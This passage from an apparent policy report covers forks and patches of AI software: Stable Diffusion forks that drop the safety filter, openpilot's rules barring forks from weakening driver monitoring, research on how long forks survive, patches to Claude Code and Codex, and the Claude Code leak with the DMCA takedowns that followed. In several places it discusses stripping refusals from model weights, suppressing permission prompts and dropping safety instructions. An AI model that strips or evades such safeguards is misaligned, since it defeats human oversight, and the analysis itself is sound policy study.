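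Leaving out Stable Diffusion's filter was only one cause of this. Kamachee and colleagues report that people at first used the model mainly to make sexual images of celebrities, whom it could already draw. Private people became targets too when new techniques let users teach the model a face from a few photographs. Volunteers then made the process easy enough for people with no technical skill, and dozens of "nudifier" applications followed. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, notes that the community's advances in realistic adult content also helped people make child abuse images. Many contributors to these advances probably did not intend this.

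Sexual uses of open video models are also concentrated on a few products. Kamachee and colleagues searched three sexual and three general Reddit forums for mentions of ten families of these models. Two families made up 86% of the results on the sexual forums but only 40% on the general ones. Search results are a rough measure, and most sexual videos do not depict a real person without consent. Still, the pattern suggests that people who want such videos use the few models that produce them well, and adapt those models further, instead of altering every new model.

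## What does openpilot show about forks of driver-assistance software?

After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights, it had little influence over what people did with them. comma.ai, an American company, has tried to keep some influence over forks of openpilot, its driver-assistance software. The company lets people change nearly everything, but it forbids them to weaken a few safety features and bans violators from its servers.

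openpilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. It works with more than 300 car models and runs on a small device that the owner connects to the car's electronics. Owners can install a fork by typing its web address into the device during setup, so trying one takes little technical skill.

### From cancelled product to open source

George Hotz, comma.ai's founder, first planned to sell a finished product called the Comma One. In October 2016 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, sent him a letter about it, which The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016) describes as a request for information with fifteen standard questions. Hotz cancelled the product, saying that dealing with regulators and lawyers wasn't worth it. Fortune (2016) reported that California's motor vehicle department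 had already sent him a cease-and-desist letter that January. He had replied that the state's rules didn't cover the Comma One because a driver had to supervise it constantly.

About a month after the cancellation, comma.ai published its code. In December, Fortune (2016) wrote that the release was meant to get around regulators and improve the software quickly. Within half a day of the release, people on a forum were trying to adapt the code to older Teslas and the Ford Fusion. NHTSA told Fortune it had no comment on comma.ai.

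openpilot had 73 drivers in August 2017, according to Fortune (2017). In July 2025 the company put its fleet at 20,000 users, a figure it repeated in *openpilot 0.10*. By 21 November 2026, Star History's *commaai/openpilot* showed about 11,400 forks on GitHub, but many of these are probably personal copies that nobody else installs.

Better figures exist for sunnypilot, a fork with extra driving features. Sunnypilot's *A New Chapter* (2024) reports over 2,500 monthly users in July 2024, up from fewer than 20 at the end of 2021. That is about an eighth of the number of users comma.ai counted a year later. The comparison is rough, because comma.ai did not explain how it counted users or whether it included people who run forks. Still, sunnypilot reached a substantial share of the hardware's owners.

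### How the safety design works

comma.ai based openpilot's safety design on three principles, which it explains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated blog post. The driver must always pay attention and must always be able to take back control immediately. The car must also never change course too quickly for the driver to react.

A camera faces the driver, and the software sounds an alert if the driver seems distracted or asleep. According to *Driver Monitoring*, a community guide, comma.ai added this feature in version 0.5, when it was still experimental and off by default. Before that, a driver could go more than six minutes without touching the wheel, long enough to travel over 10 km at 100 km/h.

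A separate microcontroller called the panda makes sure the driver can take back control. It sits between openpilot's main computer and the car's internal network, so every command to steer or accelerate passes through it. The panda tracks whether openpilot may control the car. Turning on cruise control gives permission. When the driver cancels cruise control or presses the brake, that permission is withdrawn and the panda blocks any command the main computer sends.

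The panda also enforces limits on how hard openpilot can steer and accelerate. comma.ai bases these limits on international standards for driver-assistance systems, according to its *Safety* page. Under the steering limit, openpilot needs at least 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. openpilot is supposed to use only the commands that the car's manufacturer designed for driver assistance, so the manufacturer's own limits still apply.

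A car in the middle of its lane is roughly one metre from the lane's edge. If openpilot made a serious mistake while the driver looked away for two seconds, the car could end up in the next lane even if the panda worked perfectly. The steering limit therefore protects people only if the driver is paying attention.

The panda's code can be simple because openpilot only assists a driver. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that such a system can always safely do nothing, since the driver is supposed to be in charge. The panda can therefore reject a command without working out a better one. Software for a driverless car would have to find a better command, because there is no driver to take over.

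### A small core outside the neural network

Openpilot had about 50,000 lines of code and more than 230 contributors, according to a thesis on the project (Fontana, 2021). Nobody could check every change to a program of that size for its effect on safety. The neural network that chooses the car's path is even harder to check because its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

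comma.ai's answer was to keep the limits and the brake check out of the network. "None of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network," the blog post says. People who fork the software can therefore swap the driving model, redesign the screen or change how smoothly the car brakes, and the panda will still block a command that exceeds the limits.

This separation has become more important as comma.ai has handed more of the driving to neural networks. In 2026 the company released a driving model trained entirely inside a neural-network simulator. The safety checks remained simple comparisons with fixed thresholds. According to *openpilot 0.11*, developers therefore only need to test values close to each threshold, which cut the time for the safety tests by 31%.

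Comma.ai also checks that its safety tests catch errors. A program makes small deliberate errors in the safety code, and the tests should then fail. A new version of this program takes 30 seconds instead of 45 minutes, so people who maintain forks can check their changes quickly. The company's opendbc project, which now contains the safety code, has tests for each car variant and requires them to run every line of that code.

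The blog post's claim is too strong for driver monitoring, though. A trained model on the main computer checks whether the driver is looking at the road. The panda has no camera, so it can't detect whether a fork has switched the monitoring off. The steering limits mean little without driver monitoring, but it is outside the protected code, so comma.ai has to rely on a rule to protect it.

### The rules for forks

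The rules have changed since the blog post, which told people not to change the panda's code or the driver monitoring but mentioned no penalty for doing so.

| | Early blog post | *Safety* page, as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Keep either the camera or a check for hands on the wheel, at full strictness | Do not disable or weaken it |
| Safety code | Leave it alone | Changes allowed if the full test suite stays and every test passes |
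| Checks for excessive steering or acceleration | Not listed separately | Do not disable or weaken them |
| Name | No rule | No use of the openpilot trademark if the fork changes the safety code |
| Penalty | None stated | comma.ai bans the developer and the fork's users from its servers |

It is unclear exactly when comma.ai added each rule. The blog post refers to the EON, an early comma.ai device, so it is one of the older documents. Installation instructions from sunnypilot for version 0.8.12, released around the end of 2021, already warn of bans, so the penalty probably existed by about 2022.

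comma.ai became stricter about driver monitoring but more flexible about the safety code, which forks may now change if they pass the tests. The flexibility is useful because supporting a new car can require new safety code. The tests are weaker protection against a fork's new features, however. The rules require tests for whatever the fork adds, but the fork's developers write those tests, and they may overlook the same danger in the test that they overlooked in the code.

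An older dispute suggests why comma.ai didn't rely on its trademark alone. In *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*, an undated forum thread, a developer called roxasthenobody98 quotes a cease-and-desist letter from comma.ai's lawyers. The developer had forked openpilot for Ford vehicles, which it did not then support, and switched off some safety checks. The letter "requests in the strongest possible terms" that the developer stop using openpilot unsafely. It makes a firmer demand about the names "Comma" and "openpilot", which the developer had no permission to use.

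The developer removed the names and kept the code online, as openpilot's permissive licence allows. The thread gives mainly the developer's side. One participant agreed that comma.ai couldn't control the code but thought the developer was losing credibility by claiming to put safety first while the brake check was disabled. The developer answered that another part of the software still handled braking and that the checks would return once the fork worked.

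comma.ai needs no copyright or trademark claim to refuse someone its servers. It can also refuse them to the fork's users, who never signed up to the developer's decisions but who might choose a different fork to keep their access.

### A fork that follows the rules and one on the unsafe list

sunnypilot has adopted comma.ai's policy and added its own penalty. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* forbids any reduction in driver monitoring. Pressing the brake must switch off speed control, which must not come back by itself when the driver releases the pedal. Violators face bans from both projects. bluepilot, a fork of sunnypilot for Ford vehicles, applies the same rules to its own users, so comma.ai's policy has spread to a fork of a fork.

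The rules allow large differences. One of sunnypilot's main features is steering that can stay on when cruise control is off. FrogPilot, a self-described unofficial and highly experimental fork, also offers always-on steering. sunnypilot's ban on ignoring the brake covers only speed control, but comma.ai's *Safety* page requires that the driver be able to retake manual control by pressing the brake, without limiting this to speed.

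Drivers who switch between forks could easily misjudge what braking turns off. In a forum discussion, gerrylum and Grich33 describe AdventurePilot, a fork for Rivian vehicles, in which braking turns off both steering and speed control. A driver used to that might brake in a different fork and wrongly assume that the car had stopped steering. The sunnypilot project says in its description, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, that it complies with comma.ai's policy "as accurately as possible", which is less than a promise of full compliance.

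From version 0.8.12 until July 2024, sunnypilot released its safety code only in compiled form, which is hard to read. There is no sign that the code broke the rules, but outsiders had no good way to check, and users had to trust the developers for more than two years. The project then published the source, partly because open code is easier to audit.

Apilot's developers warn users that comma.ai has put the fork on a list of bad or unsafe forks, "likely" because of changes to driver monitoring and various convenience options. The word "likely" suggests that they had to guess the reason. They advise anyone with doubts to install the official version or a fork that comma.ai recommends, and say that users are responsible for bans and accidents.

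According to the notice, comma.ai will ban a device if its owner installs Apilot and uploads data. An owner may easily avoid the ban by never uploading anything, and an owner who doesn't upload has little use for the servers anyway.

### What a ban costs

openpilot drives the car from the device on the windscreen, so a banned owner can go on using it. Unlike OpenAI's servers, which run the models that a fork of Codex needs, comma.ai's supply only extras. Owners can use them to replay recordings of their drives, for example, or to share a link when they report a fault, which a program then turns into a report with a video clip.

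Those extras are worth more to developers than to most drivers. Someone adapting openpilot to a new car needs recordings from many trips to find out why the car brakes late or drifts in bends. Losing a convenient way to collect them would slow that work, but a driver who is happy with how the car behaves would barely notice.

Forks can also build a replacement service. One fork, sunnypilot, runs sunnylink, which lets owners manage their devices remotely. Sunnypilot also bans violators, which currently strengthens comma.ai's policy, but a fork that rejected the policy could offer a similar service without any conditions.

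Selling the hardware gives the company another reason to stay on good terms with most forks. A popular fork that supports more cars can bring in customers, and sunnypilot's setup guide sends new users to comma.ai's shop. Such a fork's developers also have reason to avoid a dispute with the only company that makes the recommended device.

That bargain fails if someone other than comma.ai makes the device. In *Comma AI self driver assistant*, a thread on a forum for owners of Ford's electric F-150, a member called Free Charging wrote that at least one seller offers copies of comma.ai's hardware that have no driver-facing camera and reportedly run a version of sunnypilot with the safety code disabled. Another member doubted that such forks existed and wrote that comma.ai doesn't allow anyone to distribute them to its newest device through its site. These are anecdotes, and neither member gave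 sales figures. If the account is right, a ban would have almost no effect on the seller, who makes money without comma.ai's servers, shop or approval.

### The missing safety record

comma.ai does not appear to have published the number of devices it has banned, or the number of forks on its unsafe list. There also seem to be no public figures on crashes involving openpilot forks, so nobody can say whether sunnypilot's users crash more or less often than those who run the original, or whether Apilot deserves its place on the list.

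To compare the safety of forks using crash counts, researchers would also need to know how far people drove with each fork, on what kinds of road, and whether the software was on during each crash. Drivers who choose an experimental fork may differ from other drivers. comma.ai could answer some of these questions from the recordings that owners upload, but its bans cut it off from data on the forks it considers most dangerous.

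Regulators have offered little guidance. NHTSA's 2016 letter concerned a product that comma.ai never sold, and the agency declined to comment when the company released its code. No regulator seems to have stated a view on the fork rules since. The company says on its *Safety* page that it develops openpilot "in good faith" to comply with US vehicle safety standards, but it offers no warranty.

### The rules as policy

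Even without a safety record, the design has a clear advantage over language models, where people who wanted to avoid a few refusals could end up with a model that never refused. A driver who wants smoother braking can install a fork that still limits steering and monitors the driver. Most of the reasons people give for using openpilot forks, such as support for their car or a different driving style, are unrelated to weakening safeguards, and comma.ai's rules allow forks that offer these features.

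Keeping the protected part small also makes the rules easier to follow. A developer can run the tests to check whether a steering limit still works. Other AI software could copy this approach where a safeguard is ordinary code. For example, a coding agent's sandbox could have a fixed set of tests that every fork must pass. This wouldn't work for a trained refusal, which has no single threshold to test.

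Driver monitoring is harder to define. The rules forbid weakening it, but comma.ai keeps changing the standard it must meet. After the company added phone detection, drivers in an earlier part of the F-150 thread discussed alarms triggered by phones that were only mounted on the dashboard. One asked whether bluepilot and sunnypilot would have to adopt the change. The published rules don't cover this. A fork that keeps last year's monitoring has removed nothing, but it checks the driver less closely than current openpilot does.

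Free Charging argued in the same thread that strict but ineffective monitoring would push people towards forks with none at all. This is plausible, since false alarms irritate careful drivers as well as careless ones, and comma.ai has a good reason to reduce them. The risk of losing users to forks is a weaker argument for relaxing the monitoring, because most users probably keep the default. Loosening it would affect thousands of drivers to retain an unknown number who might otherwise leave. Free Charging also thought people were more likely to defeat a car's checks by hanging a weight on the steering wheel, which requires no fork.

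## How long do forks last, and who maintains them?

A fork of an AI product can last for years, as sunnypilot has. Most other AI forks and patches are too new for anyone to have studied their survival. Research on ordinary software suggests that many will become inactive, and early records show that some need constant repairs. Altered models, however, keep working after their makers lose interest.

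### Survival in ordinary software

Zhou and colleagues started with the 47 million repositories that GitHub listed as forks in June 2019. They selected 63,314 that showed some sign of independence, such as a new name, a year of activity, 100 commits of their own or several contributions from outsiders. They then removed, among others, course assignments, forks with fewer than three stars, and forks that had sent at least 30% of their commits back upstream. This left 15,306 hard forks. They checked 300 of these by hand and judged that 14 probably weren't hard forks.

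The fork outlived upstream in 47.6% of cases and faded in 43.6%. According to the paper, both projects stayed active in the remaining 8.8%. Its text counts 1,157 such forks, but its table adds up to 1,355, which matches the percentage. Even the larger number is too high, because it includes 576 forks that had taken over an inactive project that stayed inactive. Without them, both projects were active in only 779 cases, or 5.1%.

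Some of the successes may also have been brief, because a fork that took over a dead project counted as a success if it stayed active for more than two quarters. Some forks that were active in 2019 have presumably stopped since.

Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, got a much more cheerful result from 220 well-known forks.

| Outcome | Zhou and colleagues | Robles and González-Barahona |
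|---|---|---|
| Both projects stayed active | 8.8% (5.1% without the revived projects) | 43.6% |
| Fork outlived upstream | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Fork ended and upstream did not | 43.6%, including cases where upstream ended later | 13.8% |
| Both ended | Not counted separately | 8.7% |
| The two merged again | Not counted separately | 3.2% |

The gap probably comes mainly from how the researchers found their forks. Robles and González-Barahona searched the English Wikipedia, which rarely mentions a fork that one person abandoned after a month. They also required each fork to have a new name, a separate website or similar infrastructure, and a separate group of developers. Few AI forks would meet those conditions, so the GitHub study is a better guide to them.

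The Wikipedia study is more useful on whether forks cause the original projects to end. The original project ended in 65 cases, but in 44 of them people forked it because it was already ending or seemed likely to. Only 21 ended after a fork started for another reason.

Survival rates also depend on what counts as a hard fork. *Exploring Trends and Practices of Forks in Open-Source Software Repositories* (Hadian, Ghari and colleagues, 2022), which Zhou co-wrote, points out that the earlier paper did not rigorously justify its 30% cut-off. The researchers tried several other cut-offs on 75 families of Java projects and counted between 919 and 1,634 hard forks, depending on how much of its work a fork had to send back to count as a social fork.

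Later research confirms that sustained forks are rare. For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues collected 5.8 million forks of 2,000 popular projects. Only 3,820, about one in 1,500, had at least ten stars, 100 commits of their own and a commit within the past year. Most of the others were social forks, so this is not a failure rate.

Forks that people publish as finished packages do better. *An Empirical Investigation of Forks as Variants in npm*, by Businge, Decan and colleagues, reports 12,813 such forks on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript packages. The originals usually had more releases, but some forks overtook them. One package for capturing signatures had six releases, while a fork of it had 25.

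Cryptocurrency projects, many of which copied Bitcoin's code, had a worse record. *Attack of the Clones* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2022) examined 592 of them and found that about half had gone six months without an update. Over two years, about three-quarters disappeared or ended up on lists of scams and inactive projects. Some of these projects were scams, so their record is a poor guide to forks started by people who want to use the software.

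A large number of forks does not mean that somebody will take over when a project fails. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) found that failed projects had a median of 400 forks, but even the most popular fork of each usually attracted little interest.

### Falling behind upstream

A fork can survive and still be badly out of date. In the GitHub study, only about one in six hard forks ever exchanged changes with upstream. The maintainers Zhou and colleagues interviewed often wanted to but found it hard. One had let their fork drift so far that only minor improvements still fitted. Another had copied upstream's changes too often and ended up with half-finished features.

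Zhu and colleagues traced 33,767 changes from when each was written to when the last fork to adopt it did so. The median was about three days, but the slowest tenth took more than 50 days. Most of this time passed between upstream accepting a change and forks adopting it. The true delays are longer than these figures, because a change that a fork never adopts has no end date to measure.

Even a successful fork can be slow to adopt patches from the original project. Neovim is a hard fork of the text editor Vim, and the two still share a lot of code. *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (2026) cites earlier research in which more than half of the Vim patches that reached Neovim arrived over six months late. Someone usually has to adapt each patch by hand because the surrounding code has changed.

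Maintenance matters most for security. Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025), in *Did You Forkget It?*, traced known flaws from 7,162 repositories to 2.2 million forks that might have inherited them. They audited 195 cases from popular repositories and found 135 serious flaws that the forks had not fixed. Maintainers confirmed nine of these. One fork of the emulator QEMU had developed separately for more than a decade, rarely merging changes from the original project, and still contained a flaw that QEMU's developers had fixed.

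Users often can't tell that a fork has fallen behind. Many programs still relied on tokio-tar, a fork of a library for unpacking archives, after its maintainers had quietly stopped updating it. Researchers then disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker run code. No one was going to fix it in tokio-tar, so users had to move to another fork. The same could happen to users of a forked coding agent.

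### Patches, forks and altered models

A patch to a closed client needs the most frequent maintenance, because each client update overwrites it and some updates also move the code it edits.

Suppose a company releases five versions a week, and each has a 10% chance of breaking a particular patch. That makes 260 releases and about 26 repairs a year, or one every two weeks. If the maintainer quits, the patch has a 12% chance of still working after four weeks, or 20 releases (0.9^20).

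The numbers are invented, but five releases a week is close to Claude Code's pace. ecosyste.ms' *patch-claude-code* (2026) lists 377 tags, or labelled builds, made between 18 February and 7 June 2026 for a patch that restores Claude Code's file names. The patch has separate builds for five kinds of computer. If every version had all five, the tags represent about 75 versions, or nearly five a week.

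No comparable evidence supports the 10% figure, and in practice several patches probably break at once. NewReleases' *tweakcc 3.2.0* lists one change that repaired all of the customisation tool's patches for Claude Code versions 2.0.55 to 2.0.69. A tool with 20 patches may therefore need fewer repair sessions than 20 separate tools, though each session takes longer.

Users can avoid the problem by refusing updates, but then they miss security fixes. Someone who stayed on a March 2026 version of Claude Code to keep the file names visible would have missed the April fix for commands that were partly hidden from the user.

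A fork of an open client survives official updates because its developers control their own releases, but they have to merge upstream's changes. *Medley*, a fork of xAI's Grok Build that works with other companies' models, is set up to make merging easier. Its developers keep an unmodified copy of xAI's code beside their own version. They also kept xAI's internal names throughout, since renaming them would cause a conflict at every merge. They had to disable the built-in updater, which would have replaced Medley with the official program.

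xAI provides no security support for Medley, and its bug-reporting programme doesn't cover the fork. Medley's developers have to notice each fix in Grok Build, merge it and release a new version. A fork of OpenClaw would have had an especially heavy load. OpenClaw's 647 security advisories in its first nine months or so work out at about 16 a week, and the fork's developers would have had to check whether each one affected their version.

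A small change is easier to carry forward than a large one. Remizov's Codex fork had six commits, according to Vaughan. But it altered a part of Codex that OpenAI was still developing, and Codex went from version 0.138.0 to 0.144.4 in about five weeks, so even six commits could need frequent revision.

An altered model needs none of this work because its weights don't depend on the original developer's updates. A model from 2024 gives the same kind of answers in 2026. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) put 319,477 models, about 84%, in its low-maintenance group and 62,818 in its high-maintenance group. (The paper's text gives the two percentages in the wrong order.) Many of the low-maintenance models may simply be finished, though the same lack of maintenance would be alarming in programs that connect to the internet.

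Altered models become outdated as better ones appear. According to *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), about half of the site's 1,000 most popular models changed from one snapshot to the next, a much faster turnover than on npm. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) counted the years in which scientists' use of a language model stayed above half its peak, and found that this period was shorter for newer models.

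The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that anyone who builds on an open-weight model inherits its vulnerabilities, and that the developer cannot ensure users adopt a corrected version. An altered copy is even less likely to be corrected, because its maker would have to repeat the alteration on the new weights.

### Records of the coding-agent projects

The most detailed records are for projects that change Claude Code. In April 2026, ecosyste.ms' *Patch Claude Code* (2026) listed patch-claude-code with five stars and a latest change on 4 April. By 7 June, the project had changed again, and that month it had 21 stars. Its owner was still working on it after nearly four months, despite very little public interest.

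The much broader tweakcc had 26 contributors and about 2,000 stars, according to beam's *Piebald-AI/tweakcc*, an undated listing on a tracking site. It has a hard fork, *tweakcc-fixed*, whose developer stopped merging changes from tweakcc on 4 June 2026. The developer calls the original "essentially static" and says its recent releases mostly add support for new Claude Code versions. That description could fit a well-maintained patching tool, since most of the work of maintaining one is keeping up with Claude Code.

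By its own account, the fork supported Claude Code up to version 2.1.168, while tweakcc's latest published collection of Claude Code's instructions covered 2.1.166. At the release pace estimated above, that put the fork less than a week ahead.

Codex also has forks that follow it closely. *Codez* publishes its own packages after upstream releases, and its instructions mention a package based on Codex 0.144.4, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

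| Project | Changes | Latest dated activity | Known contributors | Keeping up with upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patch-claude-code | Claude Code | 7 June 2026 | One account | New builds for new versions |
| tweakcc | Claude Code | Within a week of an undated listing | 26 | Repairs its patches after updates |
| *tweakcc-fixed* | tweakcc | June 2026 | One owner, with fixes from at least four other people | Follows Claude Code but no longer merges from tweakcc |
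| Remizov's fork | Codex | June 2026 | Remizov | Unknown after the first six commits |
| *Codez* | Codex | Package for a July 2026 version | Unknown | Follows upstream releases |
| *Medley* | Grok Build | Undated | Unknown | Merges from an unmodified copy |

Except perhaps for tweakcc, these projects were all less than a year old when the records were made, so they can't show how long such work lasts. They are also the ones that were easy to find. A patch abandoned after two weeks would leave little trace. The same bias affected the Wikipedia study.

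### Depending on one person

Several of these projects each appear to rely on one person. Nobody had forked patch-claude-code by June, so there was no obvious successor if its owner stopped maintaining it. Users would at least notice if an update removed the patch, because the name at the top of the screen would change from "Connoisseur's Code" back to the normal one.

Contributor counts can overstate how many people are able to maintain a project. Although 26 people have worked on tweakcc, one developer, bl-ue, made the change that repaired all its patches for those 15 versions. Someone who once corrected a typo counts as a contributor but may not know how to find a function in a new release of Claude Code.

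Sometimes a new fork replaces an old one. An earlier fork of tweakcc, also called tweakcc-fixed, is no longer maintained, and the current tweakcc-fixed includes fixes from it. The current fork's developer also collected fixes that other people had proposed to tweakcc. This was possible because the code was open, but anyone who switched had to trust another developer they didn't know.

Trust is a particular problem with ready-made packages. Those from Codez carry no digital signature to confirm who published them. Users can build the program from source instead, but people who choose a ready-made package usually want to avoid that.

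Companies such as NVIDIA and the one behind NanoClaw can pay several maintainers, so a project is less likely to end because one volunteer burns out. But a company may drop a free product that doesn't bring in customers.

Altered models depend less on their makers. Sokhansanj found that downloads are concentrated among a few people's models, but if one of those people stopped tomorrow, the existing files would still work, and users would only have to look elsewhere for altered versions of new models.

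### Repairs by AI

Coding agents can now do part of the maintenance. *cc-patch* watches for Claude Code updates and reapplies its patches automatically. If the code has moved, it first searches for the same structure under different names. If that fails, it uses Claude to work out a repair, which it saves for that version. The owner of *tweakcc-fixed* provides a guide for coding agents on diagnosing faults and supporting new versions.

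*BackportBench* (2025) tested how well agents adapt a fix from one version of a program to an older one, a task much like carrying a fix into a fork. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 70.8% of the tasks, meaning that the fix worked and the program still passed its other tests. Much stronger models have come out since, so agents probably succeed more often now.

If an agent could handle 70% of the repairs in the invented example, the maintainer would have about eight left each year instead of 26. One person might then be able to maintain several patches. But the remaining eight would probably be the hardest, and someone would still have to check the agent's repairs.

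A repaired patch needs checking because it can run without working correctly. For example, if Claude repairs a patch that lists the files an agent reads, the new version might miss files read by a subagent. The list would look normal, and the user might trust it more than they trusted a bare count. A maintainer could catch this by having the agent read a few known files after every update and confirming that all the names appear. Few users of a free patch are likely to do that themselves.

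AI tools also help the companies that fork developers are trying to keep up with. If a vendor uses these tools to release more versions or reorganise its code more often, fork developers have to make more repairs, though each one takes less work. It is not yet clear which effect is larger.

### Is removing a safeguard cheaper than restoring oversight?

How often a patch to a closed client needs repair depends little on its purpose. A patch that suppressed permission prompts would break about as often as one that shows file names, because both depend on code that the vendor keeps changing. But many people who dislike the prompts don't need a patch, because OpenAI maintains a setting in Codex that turns them off. Users who want a readable record of the instructions sent to subagents have no such setting.

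Oversight features also need more careful testing. Users see immediately when an update brings back an unwanted prompt, and can complain, but they may not notice for months that an update has made a list of files incomplete. Someone who maintains an oversight patch therefore has to test it even when nobody has reported a fault.

Openpilot forks differ in a similar way. A fork that ignores comma.ai's rules can skip the safety tests, though this probably saves little work compared with what it takes to keep up with new cars and new versions of the software.

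Changes that restore or remove safety features but depend on a vendor's servers last only as long as the vendor cooperates. For example, OpenAI could break Remizov's audit mode by rejecting its extra field.

Removal has a large advantage when the change is made to a model's weights. Someone can remove a model's refusals once, upload the result and never return to it. Adding refusals is equally durable, and RealSafe-R1 needs no more upkeep than a model with its refusals removed. Changes to weights need little upkeep in either direction, but this mostly benefits removal because refusals are in the weights, while permission prompts and lists of the agent's actions have to run in a client.

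Removing a separate filter can take almost as little work. Developers who left the filter out of a Stable Diffusion interface still had to maintain the interface, but leaving it out didn't add to that work. Restoring the filter would have meant keeping one more component compatible with the rest of the interface.

People who want the abilities of the newest models have to alter each new release. Someone who did this for four models a year would have four jobs to do, compared with 26 repairs for the hypothetical patch. The earlier models would keep working if they skipped a release, but a patch that missed a repair would stay broken for its users until somebody fixed it.

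Models become outdated faster for some uses than for others. A programmer has good reason to abandon last year's model, but an old image generator can still produce a convincing fake picture of a classmate. Abusers still use first-generation Stable Diffusion, which suggests that better models don't quickly make old ones harmless.

People who restore oversight can reduce their maintenance work by reading a program's logs instead of patching it, as claude-devtools does. They can end that work by getting the original project to adopt their change. Zhu and colleagues found that maintainers accepted about 90% of the changes that forks formally proposed, although the typical fork proposed only about 7% of its commits. Coding-agent projects have offered fewer chances to get changes adopted. Claude Code is closed source, xAI refuses outside contributions to Grok Build, and OpenAI had not adopted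 Remizov's change by late July 2026.

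## Can developers, hosting sites or the law stop safeguards from being removed?

Developers have tried to stop people from removing safeguards by filing copyright complaints, withdrawing models and putting conditions in licences. Hosting sites and lawmakers have added rules of their own. These measures mostly come after people already have the files, and a model keeps working long after someone removes its refusals. Some researchers have therefore tried to limit the dangerous knowledge that models learn in training, so that there is less to unlock.

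### Copyright and the Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code by including a source map in an update. Programmers use source maps to turn minified code back into readable source. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, the leak exposed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. A security researcher posted a link, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub.

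The Claude Code leak exposed only the client. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) describes the client as the software that gives the model its tools, its instructions and some guardrails, and notes that the weights stayed private. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* (Engineer's Codex) reports that some copies dropped safety instructions. Removing those instructions did not change the model's own training.

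Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This US law lets a website avoid liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains, and no judge reviews the complaint first.

GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories at once, which it could do because it links each repository to its forks. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) acknowledged that forks can differ significantly from the original, and announced that copyright owners would have to investigate and name each one. By 2026, owners no longer had to name every fork in a large network. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that GitHub disabled the whole network because it had more than 100 repositories and Anthropic claimed that most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the parent.

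That claim was wrong. GitHub had also disabled forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which holds material such as documentation and examples. The leaked copy had apparently become part of the same network. One developer lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill. Boris Cherny said this was unintentional and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that within hours Anthropic had narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, which released almost 99% of what GitHub had disabled.

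Takedowns on this scale are unusual but not unique. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* puts GitHub's 2025 totals at 2,661 notices and 47,228 repositories, or about 18 repositories per notice. Two months accounted for nearly half of the repositories, which suggests that a few notices against heavily forked projects caused most of the takedowns. Anthropic's original request alone covered about a sixth as many repositories as all the 2025 notices combined.

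GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy* is more lenient toward repositories that infringe only in part. The user can have about one business day to make changes, which the copyright owner then reviews. This doesn't help someone who has published a whole modified client, because nearly all of the code still belongs to the company. Copyright law also doesn't distinguish between good and bad changes, so a copy of Claude Code that restored the file names would infringe just as much as one that removed the permission prompts.

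### The rewrites and the fakes

The takedown worked against direct copies, but by then the developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the program in Python. Jin published the result as Claw-Code. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that such a rewrite was meant to keep the information available without risking a takedown. O'Reilly's *Who owns the code Claude wrote* reports that Claw-Code gained 100,000 stars in a day. Many of those stars probably reflect excitement about the leak, since few people could have tested the program in that time. Claw-Code was still online at the end of April.

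It is unclear whether Claw-Code infringes Anthropic's copyright. Copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does, so companies have sometimes copied a rival's product by using two teams. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and the other, which has never seen the original, writes new code from that specification. This used to take months. An AI agent can do both teams' work overnight, but a court might not accept two sessions of the same model as separate teams. Jenkins also points out that nobody had publicly compared Claw-Code with the original, so its developers' claim that it contains no Anthropic code remained legally untested.

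Anthropic may also have trouble proving that it owns the copyright to all of Claude Code's original source code. About 90% of the code was reportedly written with Claude Code itself, and US courts have refused copyright to works with no human author. The outcome would probably depend on how many creative decisions Anthropic's engineers made. GitHub can disable a repository in response to a takedown notice without settling this question.

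A company that runs the model has a stronger method than copyright, because it can refuse to serve clients it doesn't recognise. Engineer's Codex found code in the leak that lets Anthropic's servers check whether a request comes from the genuine Claude Code program, though the check may not be active everywhere. It is unclear whether the check would detect an official copy that a user had patched. comma.ai's bans also depend on control of a server, though openpilot can drive without a server. Claw-Code's users could avoid Anthropic's servers by connecting to another company's model.

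Criminals exploited the demand for copies. Trend Micro reports that within 24 hours of the leak, they had set up GitHub repositories that claimed to offer the leaked program but installed software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Some repositories promised unlocked features. The same campaign had used the names of more than 25 products since February, including OpenClaw and NemoClaw. When GitHub removed a repository, the operators opened a new account.

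Trend Micro's scanner found 104 repositories with related keywords that were created within a week of the leak. The company confirmed that two of them distributed malware. Someone picking a repository at random was therefore fairly unlikely to get malware, but the malicious ones appeared near the top of Google's results. Taking down genuine copies may have slightly increased the risk, because people who kept searching had fewer real copies to find.

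### Withdrawn models

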